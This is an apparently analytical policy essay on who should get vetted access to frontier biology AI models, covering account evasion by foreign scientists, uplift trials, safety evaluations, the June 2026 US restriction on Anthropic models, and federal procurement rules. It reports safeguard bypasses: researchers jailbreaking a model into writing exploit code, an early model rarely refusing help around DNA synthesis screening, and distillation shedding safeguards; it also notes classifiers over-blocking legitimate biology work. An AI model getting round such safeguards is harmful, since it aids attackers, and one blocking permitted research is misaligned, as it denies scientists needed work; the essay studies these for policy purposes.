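Anthropic caught some of the other users through account records. It traced logins for the orthopoxvirus account to a network it had already connected with a banned group of accounts. Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported countries. It doesn't explain what first drew its attention to the bird-flu researcher, who had hidden behind an American server and a private email service.

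Anthropic couldn't establish what the scientists wanted. It calls them working scientists and doesn't assert that they intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that uncertainty about their aims was one reason for withholding their names. That headline makes the safeguards sound more effective than they were. In the last three cases, Claude did most of what the scientists asked because Anthropic had designed its classifier mainly to stop novices from making known weapons.

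Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious than the headline, saying that nobody can tell from these cases what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme (quoted in Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). He would want to see the researchers' publications, their institutions' affiliations, the funding, and other evidence that the country had such a programme. Hidden accounts could be a sign of secret weapons work, or they could mean that scientists in blocked countries wanted the best tools for their careers.

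Koblentz also warned against treating a military connection as proof, since the US military pays for infectious-disease research to protect its own troops. Such military funding may become more common. According to Gounder, a new agreement could move up to $2 billion from the NIH to the Pentagon for biodefense and pandemic preparedness.

Anthropic separately checked 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. From this and its other findings, it concluded that the strongest biology capabilities can be offered safely only through programmes for trusted users, because a classifier can't reliably detect an expert's intent.

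I think the cases support this only in part. They show that filtering questions isn't enough, but these scientists worked at real institutions and had plausible medical aims. If they had worked in a country Anthropic serves, some of them might well have passed a review.

### What a trial with novices found

How much this matters depends on how much a model helps. In the largest laboratory experiment on the question, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

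Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on five tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus from gene therapy. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from. The AI group could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

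On the main measure, completing the three central tasks, four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%), so there was no sign that AI helped beginners finish. It did seem to help them get started. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and 69% of the group grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

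The models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners couldn't easily spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Before it began, the researchers had assumed success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. By their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

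The models are also old, since most of the trial took place before GPT-5 came out. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. The trial is good evidence that beginners with mid-2025 models struggled in a real laboratory, but much weaker evidence about how beginners would do with late-2026 models.

### Why an insider is different

The trial says even less about trained insiders, who already have many of the things the beginners lacked. Suppose a project succeeds only if someone has both the right knowledge and the right hands-on skill, and that the two are independent. The chance of success is then the chance of having the knowledge multiplied by the chance of having the skill. With invented figures, a model that improves only knowledge has very different effects on different people:

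| Person | Knowledge, without and with the model | Hands-on skill | Chance of success, without and with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20%, then 60% | 10% | 2%, then 6% |
| Trained biologist outside their own field | 20%, then 60% | 90% | 18%, then 54% |
| Specialist in their own field | 80%, then 90% | 90% | 72%, then 81% |

The trained biologist outside their own field gains 36 percentage points from using the model, compared with four for the novice and nine for the specialist, who has less to learn from it. An insider can also recognise many of the model's mistakes and may already have a laboratory and materials. Evidence that a model gives novices little help therefore doesn't rule out substantial help for an insider, and vetted programmes admit trained biologists almost by definition.

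### What newer tests show

Tests of 2026 models are consistent with this, although most measure answers and plans rather than laboratory work. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert tested on all four of its knowledge benchmarks. SecureBio's scientists thought the model gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks, but they still had to supply judgement that the model lacked.

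In Anthropic's September tests of Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts thought the model's help was comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, while a third scored it zero. Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows to try to plan a harmful project with the model. Reviewers found significant gaps in their plans, and the fellows said they had to draw on their own expertise to get useful answers.

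Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2, saved more time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the company's results from an exercise about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Teams had 16 hours to produce a plan, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the plans probably wouldn't have worked.

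In a more open-ended test of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a version without safeguards would produce dangerous ideas in response to minimal prompts. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their conclusion that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. This is reassuring about attackers who have no ideas of their own, but an insider may already have a plan and need help with only one step.

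SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) likewise found no distinct step change in biological capability. More worryingly, with the external classifiers off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests to help get around synthesis screening. OpenAI corrected this before release, and the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

The public model's classifiers would have caught such a lapse. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has no such automatic blocking, which is a good reason to let outsiders test the vetted models as thoroughly as the public ones.

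It is also unclear whether these tests would give enough warning. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic depended on labour-intensive human evaluations for its finding on novel weapons. The latest automated test for the novel-weapons threshold that MCNAIR knew of was from May 2026. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the threshold, but asked what score would have crossed it and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance.

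A trial like the one with the 153 novices, but with trained biologists and a current model, would be more useful than another benchmark. It could use harmless organisms and ask the biologists to work outside their own specialities. Health agencies would also learn from it how much the model helps honest staff.

### Do defenders gain more if they go first?

The main argument for accepting these risks is that defenders should have the tools before attackers do, which is also the reasoning behind OpenAI's "defensive acceleration". It assumes that the capabilities will eventually spread whether or not one company shares them with a health agency. If so, withholding them from everyone would waste the time defenders have before attackers get them.

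Defenders can also do more with the same model. Livermore can make and test hundreds of designs openly, with skilled staff and a supercomputer. An attacker usually has to work in secret, with fewer people and little chance to test anything. If a model's suggestions are often wrong, the side that can test them gains more. This is probably the strongest part of the argument, but it applies much less to a state weapons programme, which can have laboratories as good as Livermore's.

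A more general difficulty is that biological defences take a long time to build. In computer security, a company that finds a flaw first can often send a correction to millions of machines within days. People can't download immunity. Suppose defenders get a model 12 months before attackers get something equally good, and start work at once. The building times here are invented:

| Defence | Time to build | Ready if defenders get no lead | Ready with a 12-month lead |
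|---|---|---|---|
| Better synthesis-screening software | 6 months | 6 months after attackers get the model | 6 months before |
| A new vaccine, tested and stockpiled | 5 years | 5 years after | 4 years after |
| Better ventilation in public buildings | 15 years | 15 years after | 14 years after |

A year's lead closes the gap completely for the software but removes only a fifth of it for the vaccine. It hardly matters for ventilation, which depends on money and builders and doesn't need a frontier model. The lead is still worth having, since a vaccine that arrives a year sooner could save many lives. But the case for early access is much stronger for people who build screening systems or diagnostic tests than for biodefense projects in general.

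The lead may also be short. Other developers catch up, and some publish their models for anyone to download, after which they can't monitor use or cut off access. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, speeds this up. Anthropic reports that it disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories to distill Claude. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, and Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models openly.

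In Anthropic's own research, a model trained this way could gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied answers contained little biology, and it didn't inherit Claude's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude, so others should check this finding. But the chikungunya platform had already shown that users will switch to a more permissive model when Claude refuses.

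The spread of open models weakens the case both for and against vetted access. If an insider can download a model that is nearly as good and use it unmonitored, his approved account adds little danger. An approved account also adds little benefit for an honest laboratory that can download the same model. Both the danger and the benefit are greatest just after a company releases a much stronger model, when approved users can do things that nobody else can.

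This favours introducing each new model slowly, as OpenAI chose to do with GPT-Rosalind-6, and choosing carefully who gets access first. A developer of screening software could use a few months of early access to build a working defence, and may not need the model's most dangerous answers. A team trying to predict how a virus will escape future vaccines does need those answers, and the vaccine that would justify the risk might still be years away.

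## How much say do governments have over the models and who may use them?

In the United States and Britain, the companies still decide how quickly to introduce a model and who gets it first. Governments influence those decisions mainly by testing models before release. In June 2026 the US government went much further, with an order that took two of Anthropic's models offline for up to 19 days. Concern about hacking was behind that order and most of the government's other actions on frontier models that year. Health agencies had little visible part in any of them.

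### What the testing institutes receive

CAISI, the American testing body, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its current name in June 2025. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the news site MeriTalk.

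The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can also assess a model again after its release. By the time of the agreements, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, which is useful in biology because a realistic test question may be sensitive.

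NIST's announcement doesn't include the text of the agreements, so outsiders can't tell how much time testers get with a model or whether a company may decline to submit one.

Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS task force (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members, from November 2024:

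- the Defense Department, including its digital and AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA)
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA
- the NIH

More than ten agencies were taking part in the task force by May 2026, but NIST doesn't name the ones that joined later. The NIH was the only health agency among the founders. Its scientists can judge whether a model's answer about a virus is correct, but the CDC and ASPR know more about what happens when an outbreak reaches hospitals. The task force exists to measure the dangers of models, so a health agency that wants to know whether a model would help its staff has to find out some other way.

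Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, isn't a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. In May 2025 it began trying to break OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those on ChatGPT agent. OpenAI says it gave the testers prototype safeguards, models that don't refuse requests, and design details it hadn't made public. The testers sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its products and retrained classifiers in response.

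The institute also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June 2026 launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the two governments, private organisations and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours in total on this testing.

### What a test result can compel

Neither institute can stop a release on its own authority. Their findings can lead to what NIST's announcement calls "voluntary product improvements". If CAISI found that the next GPT-Rosalind could help an expert create a new pathogen, it could warn OpenAI and inform other agencies. OpenAI would then decide, under its own framework, whether the model had reached the Critical threshold.

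A warning would still have some influence. A company that ignored one would struggle to defend that decision after an attack, and the British reports did lead to real changes. But the public may never learn what the testers found. When Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers considered Fable's safeguards "extraordinarily strong", readers had to trust the company's account of both the verdict and the evidence behind it.

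These tests also evaluate the model and its safeguards, not its users, so a clean result doesn't help OpenAI decide whether a particular laboratory should have access.

### An order about hacking

In the spring of 2026 the administration was divided over how much control it wanted. The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* reported that some officials favoured mandatory vetting of all new models. Others wanted companies to submit models for review as a condition of government contracts.

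The draft order that companies saw in May was voluntary and gave the government 90 days with a model before release. Some in the industry had pushed for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The White House invited company leaders to a signing on 21 May but called it off about three hours beforehand, according to Lawfare. President Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it". SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, named Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks among the order's opponents and reported that OpenAI had supported it.

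Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, less than two weeks after the postponement. The text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) sets up a process with three main parts:

1. The director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability.
2. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
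3. The developer and the government can choose those trusted partners together.

The order explicitly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing of new models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) nevertheless called the order a notable turn for an administration that had mostly been removing AI rules. The provision on trusted partners may prove most important for vetted access because, as an analysis on the legal site Mondaq pointed out, it gives the government a role in deciding who gets a model early.

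The order doesn't mention biology, so GPT-Rosalind could become much better at virology without becoming a covered model, as long as its hacking skills stayed below the threshold. A biodefense laboratory, however, might have to wait up to 30 days for a general-purpose model because the model is good at hacking. The health department isn't among the agencies named to design the process, although others can join "as appropriate".

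The order also directs Homeland Security to help rural hospitals and local authorities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A small hospital might get federal help to use a frontier model for cybersecurity, but not for work on infectious disease.

Choosing between 30 and 90 days would be difficult in biology too. OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-6 149 days apart. If each version had gone through a 90-day review, approved scientists would have spent about 60% of that interval waiting for a model that was otherwise ready. With a 30-day review, they would have spent about 20% of it waiting. But a month is too short for the most informative kind of test. The Boston trial with 153 novices took eight weeks of laboratory work, not counting recruitment and analysis, so it would have fitted into the 90-day review in the May draft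 but not the 30-day review Trump signed.

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, which made it due on 1 August. The White House announced that it had met the deadline but wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A laboratory that hopes to become a trusted partner therefore can't read the rules for choosing one. It also can't use the order to challenge a rejection in court, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

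Later announcements didn't make the system mandatory. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported a voluntary agreement that followed a White House meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies in late September. Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

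### The restriction on Fable and Mythos

The government's one binding intervention came ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected cybersecurity partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models; Anthropic suspended them for everyone |
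| 23 June | A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the restriction |
| 26 June | Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain American organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the restriction |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 |

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. It applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models completely.

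Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the letter to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models and found that even its small Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the demonstration. A senior administration official, however, blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

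Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also caught more harmless coding requests. Fortune reported that Lutnick cited "significant progress" when he cleared Mythos for "certain trusted partners". The same remedy could hinder legitimate work in biology, where classifiers already block a great deal of it. If the government treats a narrow weakness as grounds for withdrawing a model, a company has a strong reason to block even more.

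The June restriction probably did little harm to biodefense, because Fable was blocking most biology and Anthropic hadn't yet opened Mythos to biologists. The same restriction would do more harm now, because a laboratory using Mythos to study an outbreak could lose the model in an evening for reasons unrelated to biology. Even if Anthropic could check nationality, a foreign postdoctoral researcher at an American laboratory would still lose access.

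### Is an AI model's answer an export?

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular kind of export. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

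According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter rested on two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, deals with military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries that includes Russia and China, which makes it an odd basis for a restriction that also covered people such as Canadian doctors. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

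Even if these provisions covered the models, Commerce would have to show that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. American law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. So an engineer in California may need a licence to give secret source code to a foreign colleague.

A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer, but never gets anything like source code. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay on the company's computers. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it said that merely potential access to a technology isn't a release. According to the essay in the *Harvard Law Review*, the government's position is therefore "a considerable stretch".

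The government's best reply is probably to point to the risk of distillation. But the export rules don't treat sharing a finished program as a deemed export, even though engineers can work backwards from it to something like its source code.

Legion Legaltech made a similar argument about access in its lawsuit. Commerce lifted the restriction a week after the filing, which may have left the court little reason to rule. The same dispute could therefore return with the next model.

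The government might have a stronger case if its concern were biology. Just Security notes that the export-control statute lets Commerce send these letters about activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction, which clearly include biological weapons. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a single answer from a model could count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. That theory fits detailed instructions about a controlled pathogen better than a list of ordinary software flaws. But it would justify restricting particular answers, whereas the June letter covered two entire models.

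### The government's part in Anthropic's biology programme

eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reported in June, before the restriction, that Anthropic planned to gradually extend its biology and cyber-defence capabilities to verified researchers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had said it was deploying Mythos 5 in collaboration with US officials, so the government was already involved with the model.

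Anthropic didn't say which part of the government helped it set up the Life Sciences Verification Program. The best clue is a list it published in June of the offices it had worked with while the administration was preparing the executive order. The list includes the White House's cyber and science offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national-security agencies, but no health agency.

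Anthropic may have consulted different people about biology. If it consulted the same offices, the programme probably reflects their main concern, keeping dangerous users out, more than the needs of a state public-health laboratory. The government's role in the partnership could be anything from commenting on draft criteria to approving each applicant.

The hacking order could also affect biologists indirectly, because they and cyber defenders both use Mythos. If the NSA designates a new version as a covered model, the government may help choose which partners get it early. The order's stated aims include promoting "secure innovation" as well as protecting infrastructure. The NSA, which was chosen for its knowledge of hacking, could then have a say in which vaccine laboratories get the newest Mythos first.

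After the restriction ended, Anthropic promised to give designated government agencies earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for joint tests, report serious weaknesses quickly, and share its threat reports before publication. If it kept the last promise, officials saw the five biology cases of September before the public did. These commitments are about as substantial as voluntary ones can be, but Anthropic could still withdraw them.

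### Biosecurity policy in August

Officials need their own biologists to judge a biology programme, and the White House had lost most of its specialists. The Jerusalem Post, citing a Washington Post report of 17 August, put the federal biosecurity team at about 30 people at the end of the Biden administration. After the cuts that followed, the White House at times had nobody working only on biosecurity. The Trump administration also closed the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, then reopened it in the spring of 2026 after the Ebola outbreak began.

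In August the White House was starting an initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a senior health department official, according to a Politico report relayed by The Jerusalem Post. The initiative would give the health department a place in the discussion, which the June order had not done. A former health official who led the rapid development of COVID-19 vaccines in Trump's first term was also working at the Pentagon on AI-supported defences against pandemics.

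OpenAI briefed the White House and federal agencies on biological risks, and in July 2025 it hosted more than 50 government experts to discuss biodefense. Such meetings are useful because the company knows its models best, but they also lead a government with few specialists to get much of its information from the company whose decisions it might want to question.

A 2024 rule tied federal research money to the screening of DNA synthesis orders. Trump called for a revised version by August 2025, but a year after that deadline it still hadn't appeared. A White House official told the Post that the administration was strengthening the earlier policy, which the official considered limited. Checking DNA orders is a fairly well-understood task, so the delay gives no reason to expect rules on access to biology models to arrive quickly.

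### Leaving the decision to the company

The best argument for letting companies decide is that they can act early and fast. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their biology safeguards in 2025 without waiting for the proof a regulator might need. A company can also see how customers use its model and cut off a customer the same day. A legislature would have struggled to write sensible rules for GPT-Rosalind before it existed.

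The main objection is that the company applies criteria it wrote itself, and rejected applicants have nobody else to appeal to. The company might reject a public laboratory because the laboratory described its mission badly or because a reviewer misunderstood its security arrangements. The laboratory can reapply, but the same company will judge it again.

OpenAI also sells the product it controls access to. It loses revenue when it turns away a large customer, while the harm from admitting a dangerous one would fall mostly on other people. Protecting its reputation gives the company a reason to be careful, but probably a weaker one than the possible damage warrants. It could partly address this conflict of interest without a new law by publishing how many applicants it rejects and having someone outside the sales and product teams hear appeals.

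### Giving the state the power to decide

A government can know things about an applicant that no company can find out. Anthropic couldn't establish what the scientists in its September cases intended, but an intelligence service might know whether a laboratory belonged to a weapons programme. A legal rule would also apply to every developer, so a careful company wouldn't lose customers to a careless one. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the law makes the process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

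Critics of state control fear political favouritism and delay, and the events of June gave them grounds for both complaints. In February the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk amid a dispute over contract terms. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a "bitter four-month standoff" between the company and the administration. Just Security reported speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out, since other companies received no such letter about their models.

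There is little evidence of favouritism. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, which suggests it was worried about powerful models in general. But Commerce used a private letter that didn't explain the danger, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had held both companies to the same standard. A biodefense laboratory could face a similar problem if a future administration disliked its university or its state's governor.

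How much say a government has depends largely on what kind of legal power it holds. Under a licensing system, officials would approve each model or user, which allows close control but makes even urgent requests wait for approval. A statute could instead set the admission criteria, leave companies to apply them, and let courts review disputes. This would be faster, but companies would again have to judge applicants without the government's secret information.

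Existing American laws don't give governments control over frontier models or who may use them. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, and that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state rules. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't determine who may use a biology model.

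The Belfer Center's August study considers a wider set of tools. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues make separate recommendations on general-purpose AI models, biological data, specialised biological AI tools, and DNA synthesis and laboratories. Separating them makes sense because a rule about who can use GPT-Rosalind would not cover a small design program that anyone can download. The study also has appendices on legislative proposals, companies' liability for biological harm, and the Defense Production Act.

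Liability would make a developer pay if its carelessness contributed to an attack. That would give the developer a reason to vet users well without requiring officials to decide who gets access. But a pandemic could cause losses far larger than any company could pay, and it might be impossible to prove that the attack had depended on a particular answer from the model.

The Defense Production Act gives the president broad powers over industry for national defence. President Biden used it in his 2023 order on AI to require reports on the training and safety testing of very large models. The reporting threshold was 10^26 computing operations for most models, but 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The rule gave the government information but no veto. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

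Shankar Sundaram, the Livermore director quoted in OpenAI's May announcement, advised the Belfer project and wrote its material on a national data foundry. Livermore has an interest in how freely national laboratories can use these models. This connection isn't evidence of bias, and experts in such a small field often have several roles.

### Creating an independent body

An independent body would have no commercial or electoral interest in its decisions. It could apply the same test to OpenAI's and Anthropic's applicants, hear appeals, and publish its reasons without revealing sensitive details. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the June order, argues that the public shouldn't have to rely on "institutional faith" where verifiable evidence is possible. An independent body would be better placed than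 the companies or the White House to provide that evidence.

It is difficult to give such a body enough authority and money, and then to protect its independence. CAISI is the closest thing the United States has. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). By October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited to co-manage the centre about six months earlier, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

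Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that in November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The closer link to the White House has some merit, since officials near the president can get a warning acted on quickly. But testers who answer to the White House may find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses it, or to defend a company it dislikes.

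Britain's institute is well funded by the standards of such bodies, but it can't compel a company to hand over a model or delay a release. An American equivalent with real power would need a law from Congress, not just more money, and companies would probably resist a law that let outsiders overrule their decisions about customers.

The cost depends on which job the body does. Testing frontier models requires a lot of computing power, laboratory work and specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. Reviewing users is much cheaper. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 institutions a year apply for access to biology models and each review takes 20 hours. That is 10,000 hours, or about six full-time reviewers working 1,600 hours a year each. If the companies kept doing the first review and rejected a fifth of the applicants, and half of those appealed, the body would hear 50 cases a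 year. One person could handle them at 20 hours each, although a credible panel would need several people with different expertise.

An appeals panel of that size wouldn't need to test models or have a veto over releases. OpenAI and Anthropic could set one up by contract and agree to follow its decisions, much as companies in other industries agree to arbitration. The panel would help laboratories that a company had wrongly turned away. But nobody would appeal a mistaken approval, so the panel would also need the right to inspect a sample of approvals.

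## Which contract, procurement and data rules bind an agency?

Even after a company approves a public-health agency to use its model, the agency has to follow government rules on gifts, purchases, security and records. Most of these rules would apply even if OpenAI offered the CDC a year of GPT-Rosalind for free or for $1. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their general chatbots for $1 through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency.

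### Accepting a free model

The Antideficiency Act (31 U.S.C. § 1342) bars federal officials from accepting voluntary services, except in emergencies involving human life or property. An outbreak might count as an emergency, but routine disease monitoring probably wouldn't. Congress worried that volunteers would later ask to be paid, so the Government Accountability Office allows free services if the provider agrees in writing beforehand never to claim payment. The CDC would want such an agreement, especially if OpenAI sent engineers to help.

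An agency also can't use gifts to add to its budget unless Congress allows it. Under 42 U.S.C. § 238, the secretary of the federal health department (HHS), which includes the CDC, can accept unconditional gifts for public-health work, but conditional gifts need an extra recommendation. A donated model that comes with usage limits, monitoring and a right to take it back looks like a conditional gift. Paying a dollar for the model makes it a purchase and avoids most of these rules.

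Individual scientists face a tighter limit. Ethics rules generally let a federal employee accept gifts worth up to $20 at a time, and $50 a year, from a company that does business with the agency. A free personal subscription could easily exceed that.

### Paying for it later

Federal buyers can generally spend up to $15,000 without seeking competing offers, so a one-dollar deal is easy to sign. Renewing it a year later can be harder. At a hypothetical price of $40 per seat per month, a thousand seats would cost $480,000 a year, and the Competition in Contracting Act normally requires the agency to let other suppliers compete for a purchase of that size.

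The act has exceptions, including one for products that only one supplier can provide. Only OpenAI sells GPT-Rosalind, but the CDC would have to show that nothing else met its need, which is hard to argue while Anthropic is admitting biologists to Mythos. Another exception covers urgent needs, but it normally limits the contract to a year, and an agency can't use it to make up for poor planning. If the CDC relied on a free trial and let it lapse just before an outbreak, it might have to explain why its urgent need wasn't the result of poor planning.

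The free year also gives the first supplier an advantage, because its staff learn what the agency needs and the agency's staff learn to use its product. The CDC can reduce this advantage by describing the task in its next tender, such as comparing viral genomes and flagging mutations that affect a test, and by evaluating competing models on the same sample cases.

### The White House memoranda and FedRAMP

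The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued its two main memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers the use of AI and applies extra rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and keep people in charge. Using GPT-Rosalind to summarise papers wouldn't count as high-impact, but it probably would if the CDC told hospitals to change a diagnostic test mainly because of the model's analysis. Small, time-limited pilots can get an exemption.

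Under M-25-22, which covers procurement, contracts must bar suppliers from using non-public agency data to train publicly or commercially available models without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies must also guard against dependence on one supplier, for instance by securing the right to move their data elsewhere. A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, requires language models to meet the administration's "unbiased AI" principles and agencies to ask suppliers for basic documents such as their usage policies. M-25-21 and M-25-22 exempt national security systems, so they may not protect a classified biodefense project.

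FedRAMP sorts cloud systems into Low, Moderate and High according to how much damage a breach could do. One agency can rely on an assessment made for another, but an official at the CDC still has to authorise the service there. The approval covers a defined service, so the CDC would need to check that GPT-Rosalind and its plugins are included, even if the ordinary ChatGPT is. FedRAMP assesses only security, so even approval at the High level doesn't show that a model's virology is correct.

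### GSA's new contract clause

In 2026 GSA tried to put many of these requirements into one standard clause. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), cites M-25-22 for its definition of American AI systems as those developed and produced in the United States. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) notes that the March draft would have overridden a supplier's commercial terms. The draft would also have given the government a licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose".

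GSA dropped that licence in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The law firm PilieroMazza explained that the June draft applied only where a language model processes government data, with an exception for AI built into common commercial products. According to the legal publisher PubKGroup, the draft gave the government ownership of the data, banned their use for training or commercial purposes, and required incidents to be reported within 72 hours. OpenAI's published biology terms give the customer only 24 hours to report suspected misuse to the company, so an agency could have less time to report than its supplier.

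GSA issued the clause on 1 October as a "deviation", which lets contracting officers use it before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October with further changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). An agency therefore can't assume that its contract includes every protection in the June draft. An agency that signed earlier may not have the clause at all.

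### What the supplier may see, keep and train on

The outbreak team's twenty samples come with patient records, and the rules depend on who holds the records. HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, lets a hospital send patient details to a public-health authority without the patients' consent. Before the hospital puts the records into a model, it needs a contract that makes the AI company a "business associate" and limits what the company does with them. Once the records reach the CDC, HIPAA usually no longer applies. The Privacy Act covers records that the CDC files under a person's name or number, and for some projects the CDC has also made a legally binding promise of confidentiality.

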